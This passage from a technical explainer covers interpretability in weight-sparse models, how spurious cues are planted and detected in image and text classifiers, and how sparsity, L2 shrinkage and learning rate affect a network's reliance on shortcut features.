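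The researchers applied this to Gao and colleagues' Python model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project, and Pythia-70M, a small dense model. The share of interpretable weights depends on how strictly one checks the rules:

| Criterion | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| Rule passes one test on new text | 17% to 35% | 5% to 9% |
| Robust: rule also scores confidently above the level for an uninterpretable weight | 15.0% and 9.6% | 1.5% and 0.4% |

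The abstract of another version of the paper gives a range of 12% to 31% for the sparse models. This is the share of weights whose descriptions generalise to new text, but the abstract does not give the threshold. The robust rates are the safest for comparing models because a rule can pass a single test by luck, which happened more often in the dense models.

The absolute rates are less informative than the gap between the models, because changing the language model that proposes the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but left the order of the four models the same. The rules are also limited to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could mention only the current token, and 0.83 when it could look back up to eight tokens. A rule describes when a weight matters, which is only part of understanding what the weight does.

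Individual weights can still reveal distinctions that a neuron's activity doesn't show. One neuron in the Python model seems simply to detect numbers, but different ones of its nine nonzero input weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the hardware is fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form such blocks. The Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on other work. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and conclude that nobody will be able to train the most capable models this way.

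Size is another limit. Gao and colleagues could not scale their models past tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep them interpretable, and a year later Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. Large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small models, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

### From sparse models back to dense ones

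Most people want to understand dense models that already exist. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside a dense one and connecting the two with bridges. Before each layer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. Training rewards accurate conversion and also requires the predictions to stay close to the dense model's when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

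A researcher can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and convert the change into one for the dense model. One test used a four-layer dense model and a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quotation mark, and the converted change sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. Editing a channel that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

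These are two hand-picked nodes in small models, so the evidence is preliminary. An edit can also work by a route that the dense model does not normally use, as with edits to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Related work suggests that sparse and dense versions of a model differ internally. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a trained GPT-2's attention layers sparse. The resulting circuits shared only about 40% to 50% of their structure with the original's, which the paper presents as intended. For explaining the original model, this reorganisation raises the same problem as refitting a final layer.

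Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense weights instead. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For a list of activations h, they minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²,

with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Each column of A together with the matching row of B forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Researchers can ablate these units one at a time, as they would ablate neurons.

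When Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix, the method matched the accuracy of other replacement methods with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits had fewer edges. This held for models up to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, far more than any weight-sparse transformer.

Replacing a whole model is harder because the errors build up from layer to layer. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and then retrained the nonzero entries:

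| Model | Text used | Nonzero weights | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed | 4.2 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposed and retrained | 20.6 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion tokens | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

Retraining matched the model trained with sparse weights while using 0.7% as much text. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuit in the model that was sparse from the start had little effect, or even the wrong effect, while the decomposed model's circuits passed the ablation test.

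This saves a lot of computing, but it does not show that the decomposed model is as readable as OpenAI's. About 68% of the decomposed model's weights are zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the sparse model in the comparison had no limit on its activations. Retraining also moves the decomposed model away from the original weights. Yan and colleagues inspected six leading units from a number-comparison task, and four seemed to respond to numbers or quantities and two to syntax or names.

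Some researchers doubt that dense models need untangling. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the latents of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that most neurons are already understandable. In a preliminary audit of the dense model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, roughly 90% of cases had one main job, though the figure depends on what counts as one job.

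The low rates for single weights in dense models are consistent with this hypothesis, because a neuron can have a clear overall role even when each of its thousands of incoming weights contributes too little to describe. The two dense models in that test were also much smaller than Qwen3-32B. If the hypothesis holds, sparse weights would matter less for naming a network's features but would still make it easier to trace how one feature produces another, as in the bracket circuit.

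## How do planted cues and edited inputs expose a model's shortcuts?

Gao and colleagues could predict from the bracket circuit which inputs would make their model fail. Nobody has such a circuit for most networks, but researchers can still look for shortcuts without examining a network's internals, for example by planting a cue. They add something to the training data that agrees with the label in most examples, train a model, and then test it on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on the cue. Unlike the random columns used to test feature selection methods, which carry no information about the label, a planted cue does predict the label during training.

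### Four standard datasets

Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), turns a collection of handwritten digits into a problem with two classes:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip a random 25% of the labels.
3. Colour each image red or green, so that the colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and only 10% of the test set.

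A rule based on the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in both training and the test. A rule based on colour is right about 85% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images, while one given only grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. No combination of colour and shape can beat 85% in training, so the first network must also have memorised some of the images.

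In Colored MNIST's training data, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so training rewards a network for relying on colour. The dataset can therefore show whether a new training method avoids that reliance, but not whether networks prefer colour when shape is the better predictor.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, each with a type of damage, such as blur or speckled noise. In the training set, most photographs of one kind of object have the same type of damage. The test set pairs objects and damage at random, so a network that had learned only the damage would get about one in ten right.

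In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' set of bird photographs with swapped backgrounds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training data have water behind them. The bird itself is a better cue than the background, just like the animal's shape in the cow example, so a network that relies on the background does worse than it could.

HANS tests whether language models rely on word overlap, a cue that nobody planted in their training data. The models are trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, pairs that share many words are more often implications. HANS contains pairs that share nearly all their words, but in half of them the implication fails. For example, "the judge was praised by the lawyer" does not imply "the judge praised the lawyer". *UNMASK* (Ravuru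 and Srivastava, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 52% for BERT on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, although BERT scores over 80% on MNLI. RoBERTa, which has the same design but more extensive training, reached 74.5%.

### How an average hides a failing group

The table shows made-up results for a bird classifier on 1,000 test photographs with the same mix of backgrounds as its training data.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
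|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 720 | 713 | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 228 | 217 | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 968 | 96.8% |

The classifier is right on only 50% of waterbirds on land, no better than chance, but the test set has just 12 such photographs, so they barely affect the average accuracy. Even if it got all 12 wrong, the average would still be 96.2%. If the four groups were the same size, the same classifier would average 81%. The 50% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 photographs, so a useful test set needs far more of the rare combinations than the training data has.

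The same thing happens on real data. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not, and for which of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, they mention. Combining the two toxicity labels with the eight identities gives 16 groups. Ravuru and Srivastava report that BERT averaged 92.6% on this task but only 59.0% on its worst group.

### How few examples a cue needs

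In the datasets above, the cue accompanies the label in most of the training examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how rare a cue can be before a network stops learning it. They took three image collections with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each, chose a target class, and added a fixed pattern to a few of its images. They tried seven patterns:

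- three small shapes;
- three patterns of random noise across the whole image, from faint to strong;
- one pattern that resembled a handwritten 1, which they added to images of the digit 0.

To measure the effect, they added the pattern to test images and recorded how the network's predictions changed. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

P(target class | image with pattern) − P(target class | original image) > ε.

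The threshold ε is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes. Suppose the pattern raises the probability of "zero" from 0.02 to 0.30 on one image and from 0.02 to 0.05 on another. Only the first image counts, because its increase of 0.28 exceeds 0.1. The score compares two versions of the same image, so differences between images cannot affect it.

With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly in all three collections as the number of altered images went from zero to three. In some cases a single altered image among 60,000 was enough. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had higher scores than small ones. The networks also learned to associate the shape of a 1 with the digit 0.

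Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the shortcut. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from the other classes, accuracy fell noticeably further than it did with unaltered training data once the training data contained 10 to 100 altered images. This comparison is necessary because strong noise lowers accuracy even for a network that has never seen it.

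A simple linear model shows why a rare pattern can have such a large effect. Suppose the pattern appears in a share γ of the training examples, and the model's other features leave an error of r on each of them. The model chooses the pattern's coefficient β to minimise

½γ(r − β)² + ½λβ²,

where the second term is an L2 penalty. The solution is β = r · γ/(γ + λ). Without the penalty, β equals r however rare the pattern is, because no other examples pull the coefficient back. With λ = 0.001, a pattern in one example out of 10,000 gets a coefficient of only 0.09r, while a feature present in half of the examples gets 0.998r. The penalty therefore weakens rare features much more than common ones.

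Yang and colleagues' analysis of a linear model also predicts a sudden jump as γ rises above zero, and a benefit from L2 penalties in some conditions. In their experiments with networks, an L2 penalty on the weights and random noise added to the training images each lowered the spurious score with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither removed the effect completely. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, helped only when it also reduced accuracy.

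Rare cues also threaten privacy. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a face classifier was trained on a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for anyone in front of a pink background, so an outsider could infer that the training data contained such a photograph.

### What data augmentation does to a planted cue

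Developers often train image classifiers on slightly altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, which is called data augmentation. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* that augmentation can weaken a spurious feature by making it harder to learn.

They planted a row of random pixels in photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The row was always in the upper half of cat photographs and the lower half of dog photographs, and the test photographs had no row. They then compared three kinds of training:

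- no augmentation;
- random cropping, which moves the whole picture by a few pixels;
- moving only the planted row, by up to two pixels in either direction, each time the network saw the photograph.

Moving only the row improved test accuracy, although the rest of the picture stayed the same and the row's position still predicted the label. For example, when the row was at height 9 for cats and 22 for dogs, the two positions stayed far apart after shifts of up to two pixels. A rule based on the row would have worked as well as before, but the network had to learn it at five heights instead of one, with about a fifth as many examples of each. Random cropping sometimes improved accuracy further, probably because it also varied the position of useful features such as ears.

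This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 networks learned rare patterns even when augmentation shifted those patterns, because augmentation can weaken a cue without removing it. To work, augmentation also has to disturb the cue more than the core feature. Shen and colleagues suggest that blurring a black-and-white photograph would remove the texture of grass but leave the shape of the cow. Shifting the images in Colored MNIST would not change their colour.

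### Why networks take the easy cue

A network may follow a cue even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that this happens in a small artificial problem. Each example is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, which are all +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂,

so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the XOR rule, which also defeats the F-test. The third number, x₃, is the planted cue. It agrees with the label in most examples and disagrees in a small share, λ. The remaining numbers are random.

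The network has one hidden layer and learns by ordinary gradient descent on random batches of examples. At the start of training, a little weight on x₃ immediately improves the predictions, because the average of x₃ times the label is 1 − 2λ. The same average for x₁ or x₂ is zero, so neither helps until the network combines them. The proof shows that the cue and the XOR rule both grow exponentially at first, but the cue's initial push is roughly √d times larger, or about 100 times larger with 10,000 inputs.

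Once the cue is strong, it also slows the learning of the XOR rule. The usual training cost for classifiers gives each example an influence of

1/(1 + e^m),

where m is the margin, a measure of how confidently the network gets that example right. At m = 0 the influence is 0.5, and at m = 3 it is 0.05. Most examples agree with the cue, so the network soon gets them right and they hardly affect training any more. Only the exceptions still have a strong influence, and there are few of them.

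The main theorem covers the case where the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as d grows. The network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that agree with the cue and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the training data would be enough for the network to learn the XOR rule if the cue were absent.

If the share of exceptions stays constant, the network may recover. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified version with a single neuron, in which the cue stops growing when the examples that agree with it and the exceptions pull equally hard. This happens at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ). Both groups still favour the XOR rule, which then grows at the rate

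2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ).

This rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. The network could therefore learn the right rule eventually, but learning is very slow when exceptions are rare. In simulations of the full network with enough exceptions, several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. Other neurons still carried the cue, so the network contained both features. Deep feature reweighting works only if real networks also contain both.

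The theorem covers one artificial problem and a very simple network, where "easy" has a precise meaning because the cue is a single input. It is less obvious which features of a text are easy for a language model. Experiments in 2026 on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, compared 37 features of text in pairs. In one comparison, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose, so a classifier could learn to tell them apart by language or by whether they were code. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifier sorted the passages by language.

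After 1,326 such contests, the experimenters could give each feature a single number, its strength, such that

preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

The preference is the classifier's average log-odds in favour of A on passages where the two features disagree. Feature strengths calculated from the other pairs predicted which feature the classifier would prefer in a new pair 92% of the time for classifiers made by training the whole model, and 97% for probes trained on the model's activations.

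For probes, there is a geometric explanation. Suppose that Spanish adds a list of numbers **a** to a passage's average activations and English subtracts it, while code adds **b** and prose subtracts it. The two training classes then lie at **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, so a simple probe measures how far a passage lies in the direction **a** + **b**. If the typical passage is at zero, Spanish prose lies at **a** − **b**, and its score is

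(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = ‖**a**‖² − ‖**b**‖².

The probe relies on whichever feature changes the activations more. This rule explained the results for probes well, but it was much less accurate when the whole model was trained.

The language of a passage and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn a different feature that correlates with lies in its training data. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually helped when the experimenters trained the whole model, but made little difference to probes. Language models wrote most of the passages and the experimenters checked only some of them, so the exact ranking is less certain than the general pattern.

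### Finding cues that nobody planted

Planting a cue shows what a network can learn, but a developer usually wants to know which cues a model has already picked up from real data. *UNMASK* describes an automatic way to look for them in text classifiers. For models trained on MNLI, it works as follows:

1. **Propose patterns.** The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example, such as "the hypothesis contains *no*, *not* or *never*". This gave 625 candidates. After repairing faulty code and merging duplicates, 172 remained.
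2. **Filter by statistics.** A pattern has to be associated with a label in one part of the data, after a correction for the number of patterns tested, and again in a separate part. The ten best patterns went forward.
3. **Screen the model.** Some examples contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually goes with. If the model relies on the pattern, it should wrongly predict the usual label for these examples more often than when the pattern is absent.
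4. **Edit the pattern out.** GPT-4o rewrites examples with as few changes as possible so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The line of code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
5. **Measure the shift.** The pattern counts as used if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant.

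The process costs about $10 in language model fees. It confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows some of these patterns. The odds ratio measures the association between a pattern and a label in the data. For example, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negation.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Shift in BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
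|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implication | 3.49 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| "There", "is" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Used | Not confirmed |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

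A model may not use every correlation in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava's main example is the last pattern, which has the strongest association of the ten but failed the test in both models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test had only 27 examples. BERT's average shift was well over three points, and a test of that size would miss such an effect about two times in three. The fourth pattern is better evidence. Editing 78 examples had a clear effect in BERT and almost none in RoBERTa, although both models had trained on the same data.

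The sentiment results are also easy to misread. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same process on two collections of film reviews, where the patterns were lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". The average odds ratios were about 5, but BERT used none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test, and the average shifts were below one percentage point.

The result shows that BERT did not depend on particular words such as "excellent", as one would expect if it had learned the core feature. BERT may still rely on words that express sentiment. The edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so an editor could only replace "excellent" with something equally positive. The result comes from one model and one training run, but it shows that the test rejects some strong correlations.

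On CivilComments, both models used all ten patterns. Six of the patterns were lists of words for religions, races or sexual orientations, and removing such words lowered BERT's predicted probability that a comment was toxic by 43 to 52 percentage points. These lists covered six of the eight identities that people had labelled by hand, although the process had no access to those labels. A simpler method that looked for single words associated with toxicity found only insults.

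The patterns can stand in for hand-labelled groups when developers try to correct a model. Using them for deep feature reweighting raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with hand labels. With a different correction method, however, the single-word patterns did better than UNMASK's, at 69.3% against 66.0%. On HANS, the best method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%. Correcting for the sentiment patterns, which the model did not use, left accuracy on film reviews almost unchanged at about 92%.

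### Cues in multimodal models

Waterbirds was designed for classifiers that train on it, so it is a weak test of multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. Multimodal models have already learned from huge collections of other images, and nobody knows exactly which cues those collections contain. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for cues in ordinary photographs.

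For each object, GPT-4 lists cues that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is visible. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and ask the model, in three different wordings, whether it sees the object. They do this for photographs with and without the object, and report the cue that makes the largest difference to the model's answers.

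The table gives the averages for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

| Model | Object found, with cue | Object found, without cue | False report, with cue | False report, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
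| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent and reported more nonexistent objects when the cue was present. LLaVA, for instance, tended to report birds in photographs of bird feeders. The models are small, and several are old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

The gaps also somewhat overstate the cues' effect, because choosing the largest of many measured differences favours those inflated by chance. Hosseini and colleagues did find, however, that the gaps were larger than a random ranking would produce. A more serious problem is that the photographs with a cue may differ from those without it in other ways. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden, and a model could miss it for that reason. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same objection and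 argue that SpurLens measures a correlation, not the cue's causal effect.

Hosseini and colleagues came closer to an edit by deleting the parts of the image that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35% of COCO photographs with the cue and 15% of those without it. The difference suggests that the model uses the surroundings. But these images are unnatural, and the hole may reveal the object's outline. Even on completely black images, the model reported an object 5.5% of the time.

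In a separate test, warning Qwen2-VL about the strongest cue by naming it in the prompt cut the model's false reports on photographs with the cue from 9.5% to 4.8%. But the warning also made the model miss more of the objects that appeared without their usual surroundings.

### What these tests miss

A test can only find cues that a person or language model has proposed. UNMASK represents each cue as a line of code, so it cannot test for a general topic or writing style, and it did not find the identities "male" and "female" in CivilComments. SpurLens leaves out things that its object detector can't find reliably, such as sunlight. If either method finds nothing, the model may still depend on a cue it did not test.

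Edits often change more than the cue. To remove shared words from a pair of sentences, an editor has to rephrase one of them, and the new wording may be less familiar to the model. A useful control would be edits of the same size that leave the cue in place. When a person checked 100 of UNMASK's edits, 94 kept the correct label. Most of the errors were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into something weaker. UNMASK also usually removes co-occurring cues together, so the measured shift is an upper limit on the effect of each one.

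Showing that a model uses a pattern does not show that the pattern is spurious, so someone still has to decide which features the model should use. On CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" caused the largest shift, about 67 points for BERT. UNMASK treats these insults as a spurious feature, but they are a large part of what people mean by toxicity.

Experimenters know that planted cues are spurious, but these cues may be much easier to learn than real ones. Yang and colleagues' noise pattern was the same in every altered image, whereas grass looks different in every photograph. They also tested natural cues by letting a background, such as an autumn scene, appear in training with only one kind of object. Ten such photographs significantly increased mistakes in five of nine trials, so networks can learn natural cues from very few examples too, but less reliably than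 the strongest planted pattern. Planted cues are therefore better suited to comparing training methods than to estimating how often networks rely on shortcuts in real data.

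## Does sparsity make a model rely less on spurious features?

A sparse model uses fewer features than a dense one, but whether it relies less on spurious features depends on which features the sparsity penalty removes.

Suppose a linear model has two standardised features. In the training data, the label has a correlation of 0.7 with the core feature and 0.9 with the spurious feature, and the two features have a correlation of 0.63 with each other. Least squares gives the core feature a weight of 0.22 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.76.

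The lasso admits the spurious feature first and, by soft-thresholding, gives it a weight of 0.9 − λ. The core feature's covariance with the residual is then

0.7 − 0.63(0.9 − λ) = 0.133 + 0.63λ.

The core feature enters only if this is greater than λ, so λ must be below 0.133/0.37, or about 0.36. At λ = 0.36 the lasso therefore drops the core feature and gives the spurious one a weight of 0.54. An L2 penalty of ½λΣβ² with the same λ also gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.54, but it keeps the core feature at 0.27.

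Now suppose people use the model where the spurious feature is unrelated to both the label and the core feature. The table shows the correlation between prediction and label before and after this change. The last column repeats the calculation with the two training correlations swapped, to 0.9 for the core feature and 0.7 for the spurious feature.

| Model | Core weight | Spurious weight | In training | After the change | After the change, swapped |
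|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Lasso | 0 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| L2 penalty | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The three models predict almost equally well on data like the training data, but after the change, the lasso is the worst of them in the first case and the best in the second. An L1 penalty keeps the features that predict best in training, whether or not their link to the target will last. A strong enough penalty would keep colour and drop shape in Colored MNIST, where colour is the better predictor, and would keep the bird and drop the background in Waterbirds, where the bird is the better predictor.

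*Elastic Representation* (2025) describes a similar case where two internal features of a network are strongly correlated and equally important. An L1 penalty drops the one with the smaller values, and its information is lost if the correlation later changes. An elastic net tends to keep both, but it can only choose among features the network has already learned, and those may be too similar to help.

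### Adding worst-case noise to LassoNet

*Adversarial LassoNet* tries to steer the selection away from spurious features by changing what LassoNet is trained to do. For each training example, it finds the small change to the input that would increase the error most. To a first approximation, this is a step of fixed length ρ in the direction of the error's gradient. Training then minimises

(1 − α) · error on the original + α · error on the altered copy,

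with LassoNet's usual penalty and constraint.

In a linear model, moving the input a distance ρ changes the prediction by at most ρ‖β‖, where ‖β‖ is the Euclidean norm of the weight vector. The method therefore favours spreading weight over several features, as an L2 penalty does. This can help the model keep a weaker core feature, but it does not identify which feature is spurious.

The results on Colored MNIST are modest. With both methods at about 97% sparsity, accuracy on the shifted test data was 47.3% for LassoNet (standard deviation across runs 4.9 points) and 51.7% for the new method (2.7 points). Guessing would give 50% in the usual two-class version of this dataset. The selected features were somewhat more repeatable with the new method, with the overlap between runs rising from 0.456 to 0.519, where 1 means identical. On a lung cancer dataset, the new method did slightly worse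 than LassoNet when both could keep only about 120 of 1,264 measurements.

### How shrinkage creates reliance on a spurious feature

In the two-feature example, the spurious feature carried information about the label that the core feature lacked. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses linear regression with an L2 penalty in a setting where the spurious features add no such information. The label depends only on the core features plus random noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones.

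Their measure of reliance, C, uses mixed examples, such as a photograph of a boat on blue water with the boat replaced by a truck from an unrelated photograph. C is the covariance between the model's prediction for the mixture and the label of the photograph that supplied the background. If the model ignores backgrounds, C is zero. A large C guarantees errors on the mixtures, where backgrounds and objects are unrelated. If predictions and labels both have variance one, the average squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), or 0.4 when C is 0.6.

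With no penalty, and enough data for least squares to have a single solution, C is zero on average. A penalty makes it positive. The simplest case has one core and one spurious feature, both standardised, with correlation ρ and unlimited data. If the label is the core feature plus noise, solving for the weights gives

C = λρ² / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²).

For ρ = 0.8, C rises from 0.02 at λ = 0.01 to 0.11 at λ = 0.1, peaks at 0.20 at λ = 0.6, and falls to 0.05 at λ = 10. Shrinkage causes the rise, as it causes the lasso's trouble with decoys. At very large λ, C falls because all the weights approach zero, which also makes the model predict badly.

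Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. The proof assumes plenty of data relative to the number of features, and core features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In that setting, a developer who tunes λ for accuracy will get a model that relies partly on spurious features. This reliance is useful on data like the training data, where an image with a blue background is more likely to show a boat.

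The theory also defines "simple" in the common remark that networks prefer simple features. A set of spurious features is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as with backgrounds that are mostly blue or mostly grey. In an experiment with boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, the researchers transformed the backgrounds to spread their variation more evenly across directions, and C fell.

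Model size also matters. Bombari and Mondelli study a very wide network with a random, fixed first layer, so only the output weights are trained. They prove that its predictions approach those of a linear regression with a stronger L2 penalty, and that this effective penalty is positive even when the network has no explicit penalty. In one simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 samples, the effective penalty was about 0.05 for the common tanh activation function and 0.005 for one closer to linear. With no explicit penalty, C was clearly positive for tanh and near zero for the other function. Ordinary two-layer networks trained on images also had a substantial C without a penalty.

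These results don't apply to the lasso, which can do better or worse. In the case with one core feature, the lasso never selects the spurious feature. The core feature gets a weight of 1 − λ, so the spurious feature's covariance with the residual is only ρλ, less than the λ it would need to enter the model. But in Zhao and Yu's example, which has two core features, the lasso never selects both without also selecting the decoy. If the decoy is also spurious, the lasso model relies on a spurious feature that least squares would have correctly ignored.

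### Large learning rates give both robustness and compressibility

In neural networks, sparsity and robustness to spurious features can appear together. Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and found that large rates generally produced networks that relied less on spurious features and were easier to compress. They measured compressibility as prunability, the average share of its accuracy that a network kept when they removed 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its neurons or filters.

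Three of their datasets were:

- **Colored MNIST**, in a version where the colour goes with the digit in 97.5% of training images;
- **Double MNIST**, where each image has two digits, and the brighter one on the right is a cue to the correct answer on the left;
- **MNIST-CIFAR**, which combines a photograph of an object with a handwritten digit that serves as the cue.

The test sets pair cues and labels at random. The table gives each method's best test accuracy with ResNet18 across the method strengths tested. The last column gives the range of each method's highest prunability over the three datasets. A method's highest prunability and best accuracy may come from different settings.

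| What varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST | Highest prunability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| L1 penalty | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| L2 penalty with a high learning rate | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% | 0.73 to 0.89 |

Changing the learning rate alone moved accuracy on Colored MNIST between 72.3% and 92.2%. Tuning the rate worked at least as well as the penalties except on Double MNIST, where the L2 penalty was slightly better. Combining a high rate with an L2 penalty gave the best accuracy on all three datasets. Barsbey and colleagues report smaller gains in other experiments. Accuracy on the worst group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% for a transformer trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour and gender are correlated, and overall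 accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 76.1% for a simple fully connected network on Colored MNIST.

An L1 penalty also helped. Accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 72.9% at the penalty's worst setting to 90.3% at its best, so a sparsity penalty on a network's weights can reduce its reliance on a spurious cue. The L1 penalty produced the most prunable networks on two of the three datasets, and nearly the most prunable on Colored MNIST, but it didn't produce the most accurate networks on any of them. Another method, for finding solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, reached a prunability of 0.77 on MNIST-CIFAR, but its accuracy never exceeded 34.1%.

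### Why confident mistakes may help

Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation based on the few training examples that contradict the easy cue. The network learns this cue early in training, so it gets most examples right and these exceptions wrong. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, which scales up the network's outputs and makes it more confident in both its right and wrong answers. As the outputs grow, the usual classification loss keeps rising for confident mistakes and shrinks towards zero for confident correct answers.

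Suppose 25 of 1,000 examples contradict the cue, and the network's margin is k on the other 975 and −k on these 25. An example with margin m has loss log(1 + e^−m), and its contribution to the weight gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), as in the XOR problem.

| k | Exceptions' share of the cost | Exceptions' share of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

At k = 5, training concentrates on the exceptions almost as if the data contained many more of them. The resulting large updates break up the parts of the network that rely on the cue. With a small learning rate, the network can keep relying on the cue and memorise the exceptions one by one.

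The researchers measured the share of the loss that came from the exceptions during training, and found that its peak correlated very strongly with test accuracy. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the learning rate also changes many other things. They describe their account as far from complete.

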